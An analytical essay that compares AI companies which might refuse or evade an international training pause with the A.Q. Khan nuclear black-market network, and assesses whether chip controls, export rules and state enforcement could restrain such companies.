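# Private AI developers as holdouts, compared with the A.Q. Khan network and nuclear black markets

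## What it means for a company to hold out against an AI training pause

A holdout is an actor that stays outside an agreement, or refuses its terms, while others accept them. In nuclear arms control, the holdouts have mostly been governments. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. With advanced artificial intelligence, the holdout could be a company, because private companies train the most capable systems. If governments agreed to a training pause, meaning a halt or cap on training AI models above a stated size or capability, a company might refuse to comply or move to a country that had not joined. The best-known case of private nuclear proliferation is the supplier network around the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until 2003–04. The case helps test how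 well measures designed for states work against private sellers, though a legal company with billions of dollars differs from a smuggling ring.

### What a frontier developer needs

A frontier developer is a company able to train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Its most distinctive need is compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres with a large electricity supply. Few firms can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to prohibit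 such systems.)

The developer also needs specialist staff and a lot of money. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data, costs the most and takes the longest. Investors have been willing to pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

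Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Copying weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them, which is why Anthropic, according to UA.News, now trains its sensitive models on isolated computer clusters that are harder to steal from. A pause on training would not by itself affect weights that already exist.

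### What a pause would forbid

Nobody has settled which training a pause would forbid. One of the stricter proposals, a draft that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025, sets thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need monitoring, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. For post-training, the further training of an already trained model, the ban would begin at 10^23. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained an estimated 30 or so models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4, so the draft would forbid new runs at a tenth of GPT-4's scale. Each government that signed would promise not to conduct such training itself and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction, including companies, to do so.

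The height of the cap also determines who could become a holdout. MIRI prices a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at very roughly $500,000. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible working rate, about 320 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, for about $10 million in hardware. A 10^25 FLOP run in the same time would take ten times as many chips and ten times the money. A great many firms and some universities could break a low cap, while only a handful of companies, all well known to their governments, could break one set near today's frontier.

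As of early December 2026, no binding international pause exists at any level, and autumn diplomacy has mostly concerned other subjects. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), which does not limit anyone's training. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a separate subject, ended on 21 November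 with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The most ambitious plan on the table is British. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027, as AP reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four proposed safeguards:

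- human control over AI systems, with the ability to step in;
- transparency from developers about risks and incidents;
- independent assessment of how companies manage those risks;
- public benefit from the technology.

None of these is a pause. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes the compact as a British proposal that does not aim to stop AI development. According to a Politico analysis that the Greek news site Enikos relayed in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, the compact would need American and Chinese consent, and few people know what form it will take.

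Some companies have paused on their own, though their decisions don't bind anyone else. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January.

### Three kinds of corporate holdout

One company's refusal could matter a good deal because the leading developers are close together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026). This is one executive's estimate, and he has a commercial interest in the race. If it is roughly right, almost any company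 in the leading group could take the lead by training through a year-long pause, and its rivals would know that when deciding whether to comply.

"Corporate holdout" covers three situations that differ in who has broken a promise.

The simplest form is refusal at home, in which the company's home state (the country where it is incorporated and run) has joined the agreement but the company trains anyway. It might train openly while it fights the rule in court, or it might conceal a run or split it into pieces that each fall below the cap. Either way, the home state has courts, police and regulators to use against it. Under a duty like the one in MIRI's draft, a government that knowingly let the training continue would itself be in breach, and other governments could complain to it.

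Relocation is harder to deal with. The company moves to a host state outside the agreement, or moves enough staff and data centres there to continue training. The host state has not violated the agreement because it never joined. The home state still has leverage over whatever the company leaves behind, such as offices, customers, bank accounts and employees with families. How much leverage depends on how much of a frontier developer can move.

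In the third situation, state shelter, the company's home state stays out of the agreement on its behalf, so the company can continue without defying its government, leaving, or breaking any law. From outside, the state looks like an ordinary holdout, and it may be difficult to tell whether the government is protecting a company, pursuing its own strategic aims, or both. American policy in 2026 shows how this could happen. A White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, and VOA quoted President Trump declaring his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The United States has no pause to reject yet, so these statements are evidence of an attitude rather than an example of shelter.

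The three can overlap. For example, a company that could credibly threaten to relocate might persuade its home state not to join, and so would not have to move.

### The tools that governments already have

Non-proliferation policy relies on a set of state-centred tools, measures that bind governments or act through them.

- Treaty duties commit a government to do something or refrain from it. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.
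- Inspection of declared sites lets outsiders check what a government has reported. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities but has no power to punish, and can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*.
- Export controls require a firm to get a licence before it sends listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Supplier states coordinate their lists through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the United States already applies export controls to the hardware that trains frontier AI models.
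- Interdiction means stopping and searching a ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries suspect cargo. On the high seas this usually needs the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies.
- Sanctions punish or isolate through trade restrictions, travel bans and frozen assets. When the Security Council imposes them, each member state has to carry them out at home and report back, Wasil and colleagues note.

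These state-centred tools can still affect companies. A licence requirement falls on the exporting firm, and a sanction can freeze a firm's bank account. But a government always has to act, so each tool's effectiveness is limited by that government's willingness and ability to use it.

These tools have a mixed record. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) cites President Kennedy's prediction that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have since had the means to make or acquire them, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. It is hard to say how much of that restraint the tools produced, since governments also had their own reasons not to build. The tools also plainly failed at times. Iran, an NPT member with IAEA inspectors,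 ran a secret nuclear programme, and inspections found it in violation only after an opposition group exposed the programme in 2002.

### Why nuclear history comes into AI policy

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an international body like the IAEA to oversee AI. Vermeer argues more cautiously that nuclear governance may suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, requires substantial resources, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor and control. Today's frontier training meets the second condition and, because it relies on chips, much of the third. But model weights are not physical, and Vermeer finds that non-physical assets are far harder to govern. He regards none of his four cases (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering) as a perfect match for AI.

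*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of how researchers use the comparison. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them by the problem they address. Some study the first years of the atomic age, including the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Others borrow ideas about strategy between rival powers, such as deterrence. A large group examines international institutions, especially the IAEA, as possible models, and a newer group draws lessons from nuclear power for domestic safety regulation and liability.

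Hatz's main finding is that researchers can often learn from the analogy even if AI and nuclear technology aren't alike. They draw on it for concepts, such as stability between rivals, and for warnings about what will not work. They also cite the boldest nuclear proposals, including the Baruch Plan, to argue that equally radical ideas for AI deserve a hearing. On this view, the analogy is also useful when it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, so it can help identify where non-proliferation tools would fail against a company.

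Her conclusion that the analogy is useful deserves somewhat less weight because she included only works that set out to draw insights from the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI. Writers who think the comparison is worthless seldom produce such works. She does discuss the critics, though, and the differences she reports from the literature are substantial. Governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, whereas private industry dominates AI. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. The release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, a point she takes from Girish Sastry and colleagues, who nonetheless favour controlling computing hardware.

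The review mentions private industry mainly as a reason for caution about the analogy. None of Hatz's four groups centres on private suppliers, and the proposals for international control that she describes are mostly addressed to governments. One of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would have participating countries restrict essential inputs to non-participating *states*. This gap matters little if a company is just a smaller holdout state, since every data centre stands on some government's territory and pressure on that government might be enough. But a company, unlike a state, can choose which government's territory it operates in. It can also spread its staff, chips and weights over several countries, and refuse a pause that its own government has accepted. The disagreement is over whether these freedoms matter enough in practice for a company to add a problem that a holdout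 state does not.

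## How the Khan network worked and how an AI company differs from it

Pakistan's government set up the Khan network in the 1970s to buy abroad what the country's own industry could not make. The people who ran it started selling only later. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes Libya as the only customer for which investigators have a fairly complete picture of what the network supplied. The accounts of Iran and North Korea are less complete, and some of the dates conflict.

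### From buying to selling

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States organised other supplier countries into a cartel that withheld nuclear technology from states without full international safeguards. Pakistan wanted a bomb to match India's and had to get around the cartel. Khan was then working in the Netherlands for URENCO, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material. He wrote to Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help. Around the end of 1975 he went home with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004) suggests that the list may have been worth more than the designs.

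Khan said that Pakistan at the time could not make sewing needles or good bicycles, so he bought what he needed on the open market. European firms "literally begged us to buy their equipment", he recalled. The Pakistani state authorised and funded the purchases, though Khan had great freedom in making them, according to *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007) by Mark Fitzpatrick, who had edited a long study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

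By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and Khan soon had surplus equipment. He seems to have ordered more than Pakistan needed, Clary writes, and his laboratory was replacing its older centrifuges with a better type. According to the IISS study, as quoted by the Independent Institute, many of Khan's European and South African partners stayed with him when he began exporting, and exports paid the European members far more than Pakistan's secret programme had. Khan also wanted money, but Albright and Hinderstein attribute his sales partly to pan-Islamic feeling and hostility to Western controls.

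Iran became the first major customer in 1987. It told the IAEA that it had accepted centrifuge designs and samples but had declined an offer of help with weapon components. A bigger sale followed in 1994 and 1995. Khan asked B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had got to know him through a contract to sell air conditioners to his laboratory, to send two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. An Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, which was brought in two briefcases and kept in the flat where Khan stayed when he visited Dubai. These details come from Tahir's account, which Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published after the network was exposed. Buyers in a secret market have no legal recourse if the goods are poor. According to an IAEA report that Clary quotes, Iran's machines often crashed, apparently because of bad components.

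In October 1990, shortly after Iraq seized Kuwait, an intermediary who said he represented Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a weapon design, help with enrichment, and materials from Western Europe routed through a company Khan owned in Dubai. The Iraqis suspected a sting and decided to ask for a sample. They later told UN inspectors that they never got one, and the Gulf War began about three months after the offer. Inspectors found the Iraqi paperwork in 1995, so the IAEA had written evidence of Khan's sideline eight years before the network fell. Both Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer.

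North Korea is the least clear case. Pakistani officials, speaking to journalists on background, said the transfers began in 1997, and Khan reportedly signed a statement accepting responsibility for supplying "old and discarded" centrifuges, along with drawings. North Korea denied at the time that it had a centrifuge programme. A popular theory is that Pakistan traded centrifuges for North Korean missiles, but President Pervez Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid for everything with money, as the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* recounts.

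### The Libyan order

Libya asked Khan for centrifuges in 1997, at a meeting in Istanbul that Tahir attended. (The Arms Control Association dates Libyan dealings from the early 1990s.) The first deliveries again came from Pakistan's surplus, starting with 20 assembled machines and then 200 more of the same old type. Libya then ordered 10,000 centrifuges of the newer type. No surplus could fill that order, and the network decided to have them made outside Pakistan.

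*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, a 2005 paper by Albright and Hinderstein, gives figures for the scale of that order. Each machine needed about 100 different parts, so 10,000 machines needed about a million. The finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year. The network divided production among about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and matched each one to the kind of part it had the materials and equipment to make.

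The best known was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in Malaysia, which made 15 per cent of the parts. If that share applies to the full order, SCOPE made about 150,000 parts with a permanent staff of about 30. Its contract was a single order worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time), or roughly $23 a part. Clary cites estimates that Libya paid between $50 million and $100 million in all, so SCOPE received between 3 and 7 per cent of the money for 15 per cent of the parts. The comparison is rough, because SCOPE made simple aluminium pieces and Libya was also paying for designs and machine tools. But it fits Albright and Hinderstein's judgement that the key to the network's success was its library of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals, since anyone who knew exactly what to order could buy the machining cheaply.

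Typically, a workshop imported metal or equipment, made a part and sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what purpose. Officials rely on these certificates when they decide whether to license an export. In Dubai, the network repackaged the goods and sent them on to Libya. Routing goods through a third country in this way is called transshipment. Dubai's free zone had few meaningful controls, and most of the items that inspectors later found in Libya had passed through it, some more than once.

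SCOPE's part of the trade looked ordinary. The company sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, and Malaysian police found no document that mentioned Libya. Tahir had told the firm that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The aluminium came from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company and was not export-controlled. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant whom Tahir placed in the factory, took back each drawing when a part was finished and said that he was protecting trade secrets. Police later showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

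The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had known nothing, but there are reasons for caution about that finding. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the prime minister's only son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, though he had no management role. Much of the police account also rests on what Tahir chose to say, and it is careless in places (it gives the number of part types as 14 in one paragraph and 12 in another). Albright and Hinderstein likewise write that SCOPE's owners seemed unaware, but they relied on the same police investigation. The parts themselves are more persuasive evidence that the managers didn't know, because they resembled those in many other machines, and a small engineering firm with a plausible order had little reason to question it.

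Elsewhere, people did know. Johan Meyer, whose South African company Tradefin made equipment for the Libyan plant, admitted to prosecutors that he knew it was for uranium enrichment. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, told the journalist Steve Coll that he was three years from retirement and could either do the job as well as possible or go to the authorities, perhaps make a fool of himself, and lose his job and part of his pension. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) reproduces that conversation and another in which Peter Griffin, a British supplier to Khan for decades, argued that the world was safer if everybody had a "big stick". Perkovich thinks that greed was the main motive and that such arguments came afterwards.

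Fitzpatrick describes the network as a loose set of suppliers and intermediaries, some of whom started deals without Khan. He counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did deals with Khan, but nobody managed them the way a chief executive manages a company. By the time of the Libyan order, the network could nonetheless promise a complete enrichment plant, with installation and technical support. Albright and Hinderstein note that only states, or large corporations with government backing, normally supply such plants. The network never finished the plant. By December 2003, Libya had many crates of parts, most of the tools for its own workshop, and documents describing a Chinese warhead design from the 1960s, but not enough parts to assemble one complete centrifuge of the new type.

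### How the network came apart

American intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by the early 1990s Western agencies suspected that Iran was getting Pakistani help, but they did little about it. When Washington complained, Pakistan denied everything, and the Americans were unable or unwilling to produce evidence strong enough to change its position. The United States also wanted Pakistan's help on other matters. It cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment programme, but within six months, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it was negotiating to restore that aid.

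By 2000, American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. Early in 2003, the American and British governments decided to shut it down, and that October they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto on its way to Libya. Officials found 25,000 centrifuge parts in five containers, packed in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, according to the Taipei Times (2008). The Malaysian police's itemised list adds up to 25,442. The shipment was about 2.5 per cent of the million parts Libya needed, so the seizure hurt the network far more by providing evidence against it than by reducing its stock.

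Even this seizure was only a partial success. Turkish-made parts on the same ship went on to Libya because nobody knew to look for them, and Tahir claimed to have forwarded another Turkish consignment two weeks later. Libya handed over the parts from the ship after renouncing its programme. Albright and Hinderstein add that early publicity about the seizure may have warned members of the network, some of whom apparently destroyed records.

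Khan's customers then exposed him. Iran, under pressure to explain the highly enriched uranium that inspectors had found there, told the IAEA in October 2003 that it had used foreign suppliers. Libya gave up its programme that December and told investigators much more. The Arms Control Association points out that Khan's clients, not his own government, brought him down, although Pakistan had taken some steps against him. Its intelligence service raided a plane that Khan had chartered to North Korea but found nothing, and in 2001 Musharraf forced him to retire from the laboratory that bore his name.

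Pakistan still resisted arresting Khan, whom most of its people considered a hero. A crackdown might also have disrupted the programme that made the country's bomb material, which Khan controlled. According to Colin Powell, then the US secretary of state, Pakistan changed course after he telephoned Musharraf in early 2004 and told him that Washington would make its information public within weeks. On 4 February Khan confessed on television and said that no official had authorised the sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, with conditions, and did not mention taking back the millions that Khan had earned.

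Khan then lived under house arrest. Pakistan let the IAEA send him written questions but allowed no outsider to interview him, and by mid-2006 it had prosecuted none of the Pakistanis it had detained. After Musharraf left office, Khan regained his standing in Pakistan, according to Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State*.

Other governments arrested some of Khan's partners. Malaysia detained Tahir but by June 2008 saw no further need to hold him. In the autumn of 2004, South Africa arrested Meyer, Germany arrested Urs Tinner, and Switzerland arrested Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer whom Malaysian police had named as a middleman. But Fitzpatrick (2007) told the US Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* that few of the roughly 40 people publicly linked to Khan were in prison by mid-2007. He explained that prosecutors had trouble turning intelligence into evidence that a court would accept, and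 that in some countries the network had broken no law. The UN Security Council tried to close this legal gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls.

### Whether Khan acted for Pakistan

If Khan was working for a government, his network is a poor comparison for private AI developers that hold out. Christopher Clary, then a researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, twice examined whom Khan was working for.

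Suspicion that the Pakistani state was involved rests mainly on how long the trade lasted and how big it was. Khan exported bulky equipment, sometimes on military cargo planes. He became conspicuously rich, and bought a hotel in West Africa that he renamed after his wife. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited North Korea in 1993, and the army chief went in 1997, the year the nuclear transfers supposedly began. The Arms Control Association says that Pakistan's military was widely believed to run the weapons programme, and that the country's export rules exempted defence agencies. Khan alleged that several former army chiefs had known about the trade. Bhutto said that officers and scientists had approached her between 1988 and 1990 wanting to export nuclear technology, which her government had decided not to do.

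In 2004 Clary contrasted this with how Pakistan had organised its bomb programme. Pakistan wanted secrecy and quick results, so it gave Khan broad autonomy and almost no oversight. Four agencies screened ordinary staff, but senior officials were vetted only by their own organisation, so Khan in effect vouched for himself. The officers who oversaw security at his laboratory were close to retirement and hoped for jobs afterwards, so they had reason not to annoy him.

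Clary also doubted that the state had a motive. General Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, favoured an alliance with Iran, but the Iranian dealings seem to have started before his term and continued after it. Pakistan already had better missiles from China when it was supposedly bartering for North Korean ones. The $50 million to $100 million from Libya was little money for such a risk, given that Saudi Arabia had reportedly paid China $3 billion for about 40 missiles. Brookings' *Out of the Nuclear Loop* similarly argues that selling to North Korea would anger China and that arming a Middle Eastern state would invite Israeli retaliation.

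Clary called the evidence indeterminate in 2004. By the end of 2005 he was more confident, and concluded in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (2005) that Khan was "largely a rogue actor". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted the thesis as saying there was no proof that the state knew, and that for Pakistan the dangers were "too great, the benefits too small".

The argument from motive is stronger than the argument from lack of proof, which counts for little because Pakistan's government has let no outsider interview the main witness. But the argument from motive treats Pakistan as a single decision-maker, and a general might have approved a sale that made no sense for the country.

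Fitzpatrick argues that Khan was both an official and a private trader, to degrees that varied with the deal, and this fits the record better than either extreme. His purchases for Pakistan were state business, while his sales to Libya were almost entirely private. Albright and Hinderstein regard the sale to North Korea as the one the government was most likely to have known about or approved. Even in the Libyan case, Khan relied on designs, contacts and a reputation he had acquired at public expense, and successive governments had protected him by denying everything and blocking investigations. The case is therefore weak evidence about private actors with no state behind them. It more closely resembles state shelter, which can be hard to identify from outside. Two decades of intelligence work did not settle whether Pakistan was complicit or merely negligent.

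### Where an AI company would fit

Khan sold nuclear capability to governments that lacked it, whereas a frontier AI developer keeps the capability it makes. Its customers usually pay to use a model on computers the company controls, without receiving the weights. The developer is therefore at the end of the supply chain, roughly where Libya was in the nuclear trade. Khan was more like an illicit chip trader who obtains export-controlled AI chips under false pretences and resells them to a buyer who could not get a licence.

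| Role | In the Khan case | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who wants the capability | Libya, Iran, North Korea | Frontier developer that trains past the cap | The developer already has the know-how, but it governs no territory |
| Broker | Khan and middlemen such as Tahir | Illicit chip trader | The trader sells hardware and need not know how to train a model |
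| Source of know-how | Khan's library of designs and manuals | The developer's researchers and its model weights | The developer profits from keeping these to itself |
| Maker or supplier who does not know the purpose | SCOPE and the metal dealer | Firms that assemble servers or rent out compute | The few firms that make the chips know what they are making |
| Transit point | Dubai | Third country where chips change hands | A user can also rent compute from abroad, so that no goods cross a border |
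| Protecting government | Pakistan | Home state or host state | A government could shelter a company openly |

A company that refuses a pause at home has probably already bought its chips legally, so it needs no smuggler. Export controls and interdiction work on goods in transit and would do little to stop it. The lessons of the Khan case apply most directly to a company that has moved to a host state outside the agreement. It would need replacement and additional chips, and if the countries that make them refused to sell, it might turn to an illicit trader, much as Libya turned to Khan.

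The comparison between the developer and Libya also has limits. Libya was sovereign, and no court could order its government to stop. A company is subject to a government with police and tax inspectors, so it should be easier to restrain if that government wants to. But Libya had bought nearly all of its expertise, so when the network collapsed, it had crates of parts and little ability to finish the plant alone. A developer that lost its suppliers would still have its researchers, installed chips and weights, and could continue training until the hardware wore out or became outdated.

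The legal difference between a smuggling ring and a respectable company is smaller than it looks. Fitzpatrick writes that nuclear black-market trade is often not explicitly illegal. Clary points out that Pakistan broke no law by sharing its technology, because it had never joined the NPT. Griffin boasted that his shipments had always complied with the export controls in force. The main difference is how much each side has to lie. Khan's middlemen depended on false statements about who would use the goods, and prosecutors could charge them for those statements. Before a pause becomes law, an AI developer can truthfully say what its chips are for. Afterwards, it can challenge the rule in court or lobby to change it, which no member of the Khan network could have done.

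Today's leading AI developers are far larger than the Khan network. Clary's higher figure for Libya's payments is $100 million, while these companies raise billions. Their largest training runs use too many chips and too much power to hide in a workshop like SCOPE's. The comparison fits better if governments set a low cap on training. At the 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty, the necessary chips would cost about $10 million, roughly three times what SCOPE charged for its parts. A violator on that scale could be small, obscure and dispersed, and would look much more like Khan's suppliers than like Anthropic.

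Secrecy protected Khan's network, which unravelled within months of being exposed. Exposure would threaten a frontier developer much less, because everyone knows that it exists, where it is and roughly what it does. It could still hide a single training run that breaks the rules, or the true size of one. That would be harder in one way than hiding SCOPE's order, because the engineers on a large run would generally know what they were training, while the machinists in Malaysia could not tell a centrifuge part from an oil-industry part. But Geiges's case is a reason not to rely too much on such people. He understood enough to worry, but he considered his pension and the chance that the work might be legal, and he carried on.

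Khan resembles a frontier developer more in his official job than in his smuggling. He ran the organisation that had produced something his country badly wanted, and his government gave him freedom because of those results. It later hesitated to discipline him, partly because it still needed the programme he controlled. A government that came to depend on one company's models for its defence might hesitate to discipline that company for the same reason.

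Centrifuges and AI models also spread in different ways. Governments could trace and seize the heavy equipment Khan sold, but not his designs, and Albright and Hinderstein worried that former members could build a new network around copies of them. Model weights are closer to the designs in this respect, but they are also a finished product. Libya still needed a million parts after it bought the designs, whereas someone who obtained a developer's weights would need only enough chips to run the model, which is far fewer than it takes to train it. Most leading developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so they are unlikely to sell them as Khan sold his drawings. But Khan began by exporting surplus equipment after his laboratory had moved on to a better centrifuge, and a developer's older models also lose their commercial value. A company in financial trouble, or one cut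 off from its usual markets because it had refused a pause, might be more willing to sell those older models.

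## Four views on whether non-proliferation tools would reach a company

Writers on AI governance have given roughly four answers to whether tools designed for states would be enough to restrain a company. Most of them were writing about something slightly different, such as relocation, export policy or liability law, and only MIRI's proposal involves a training pause. Applying their arguments to a company that refuses a pause sometimes requires an inference the writers did not make.

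### A strong state can stop its own company

The simplest view is that a company never holds out alone. Every frontier developer has its headquarters and executives in some country, and the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, have very strong governments. A government that joins a pause can make its companies comply. If it stays out, the government is the holdout, and other states can deal with it as they have dealt with earlier holdout states, so the company adds no separate problem.

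The obvious objection to this argument is that a company could relocate. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay Woodruff wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, addresses this objection. Woodruff imagines a company that wants to escape US government control, perhaps after a political quarrel or because of strict federal rules. If it moved its headquarters but kept renting computers from American cloud providers, the government could still enforce its restrictions through those providers. To become truly independent, the company would have to move chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including model weights. Woodruff argues that existing export-control and emergency economic powers let a president block all of these except the staff, without asking Congress.

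The company could not leave quietly, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate the move. Some might leave with only their savings and knowledge. Woodruff thinks they would then fall behind, unless the company was already extremely far ahead, and the US government could press chip makers not to supply them. Woodruff compares news of the move to Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada, and expects officials, Congress and most of the public to support stopping the company.

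Woodruff concludes that frontier companies probably cannot leave their home states, and so cannot use the threat of leaving to avoid regulation. If that is right, a home state could join a pause without worrying that its companies would move elsewhere.

But enforcing a pause would be harder than keeping a company in the country, though easier than nationalising it. Woodruff notes that blocking an exit is much easier than nationalisation, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress, and that strong government control short of ownership may also be hard to achieve. A pause would need a law or order forbidding particular training runs, and Woodruff does not argue that Washington would adopt one. A government able to freeze a company's accounts and jail its executives could plausibly enforce such a ban if it wanted to. But Woodruff's evidence of political will mostly shows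 that Washington wants to keep America's lead in AI. A government with that motive would stop a company from emigrating, but it would also have a reason to stay out of a pause.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* doubted that export law currently covers model weights, and argued that over two years or more the location of today's chips matters less than where new ones go. They also cited Nvidia's sales to China as a sign that the US government does not always put control first. Woodruff accepted this as weak evidence, but replied that chip sales make money for American firms and that a government can tighten them later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, is also sceptical that Anthropic could simply move to Canada or Europe, but thinks other democracies could offer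 worried developers better conditions, as a hedge for the companies and a counterweight to the United States. Woodruff expects even a gradual shift of staff and data centres to provoke a backlash.

The view would be wrong if a frontier company left its home country and stayed at the frontier, or if a government signed a pause and then could not make a company on its own soil obey. The case where a government shelters a company is harder to classify, because if the company shaped that government's policy, foreign governments may be pressuring the wrong party.

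### Whoever supplies the chips can stop the company anywhere

A company that did get out would still need chips, so advocates of chip controls care less about where a company is than about who sells to it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and thinks another jump of that size is possible by 2030. That would require a data centre with tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost no company could afford that, so governments could focus on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world". Those companies depend on a supply chain that the United States and a few of its allies control, and they have to keep buying because each generation of chips is soon out of date.

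Belfield would use that dependence at home and abroad. At home, a government would not let a developer that refused oversight build up a large stock of advanced chips. Abroad, members of a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, would commit not to export such chips in quantity to any state that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The agreement would bind states, but it would also reach companies, because a company that moved to a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, could not buy chips. Belfield expects supplier countries to cooperate because they would not want a haven to undercut their own rules and industries.

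Belfield wants supervised training to continue, ideally in a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, and his argument needs revision before it can support a pause. Old chips are a handicap when rivals are training on new ones, but during a pause, rivals who comply are not training above the cap. A company with two-year-old chips could overtake them by continuing to train above it, so the chips it already owned would matter far more than Belfield's argument suggests.

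Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take existing chips more seriously in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft treaty. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if those are a small share of the world's total. The coalition they propose would find chips through intelligence agencies, power-consumption data, inspections and whistle-blowers, and would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored site. They acknowledge that because the draft lets monitored chips keep running, a country that abandoned the agreement could start training quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and chip factories instead, that country might need a decade or more, but they chose the milder option so that people could keep using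 today's AI.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. According to the paper, the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. If a country stayed out, the coalition would start with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then impose sanctions, and if necessary disrupt AI projects there.

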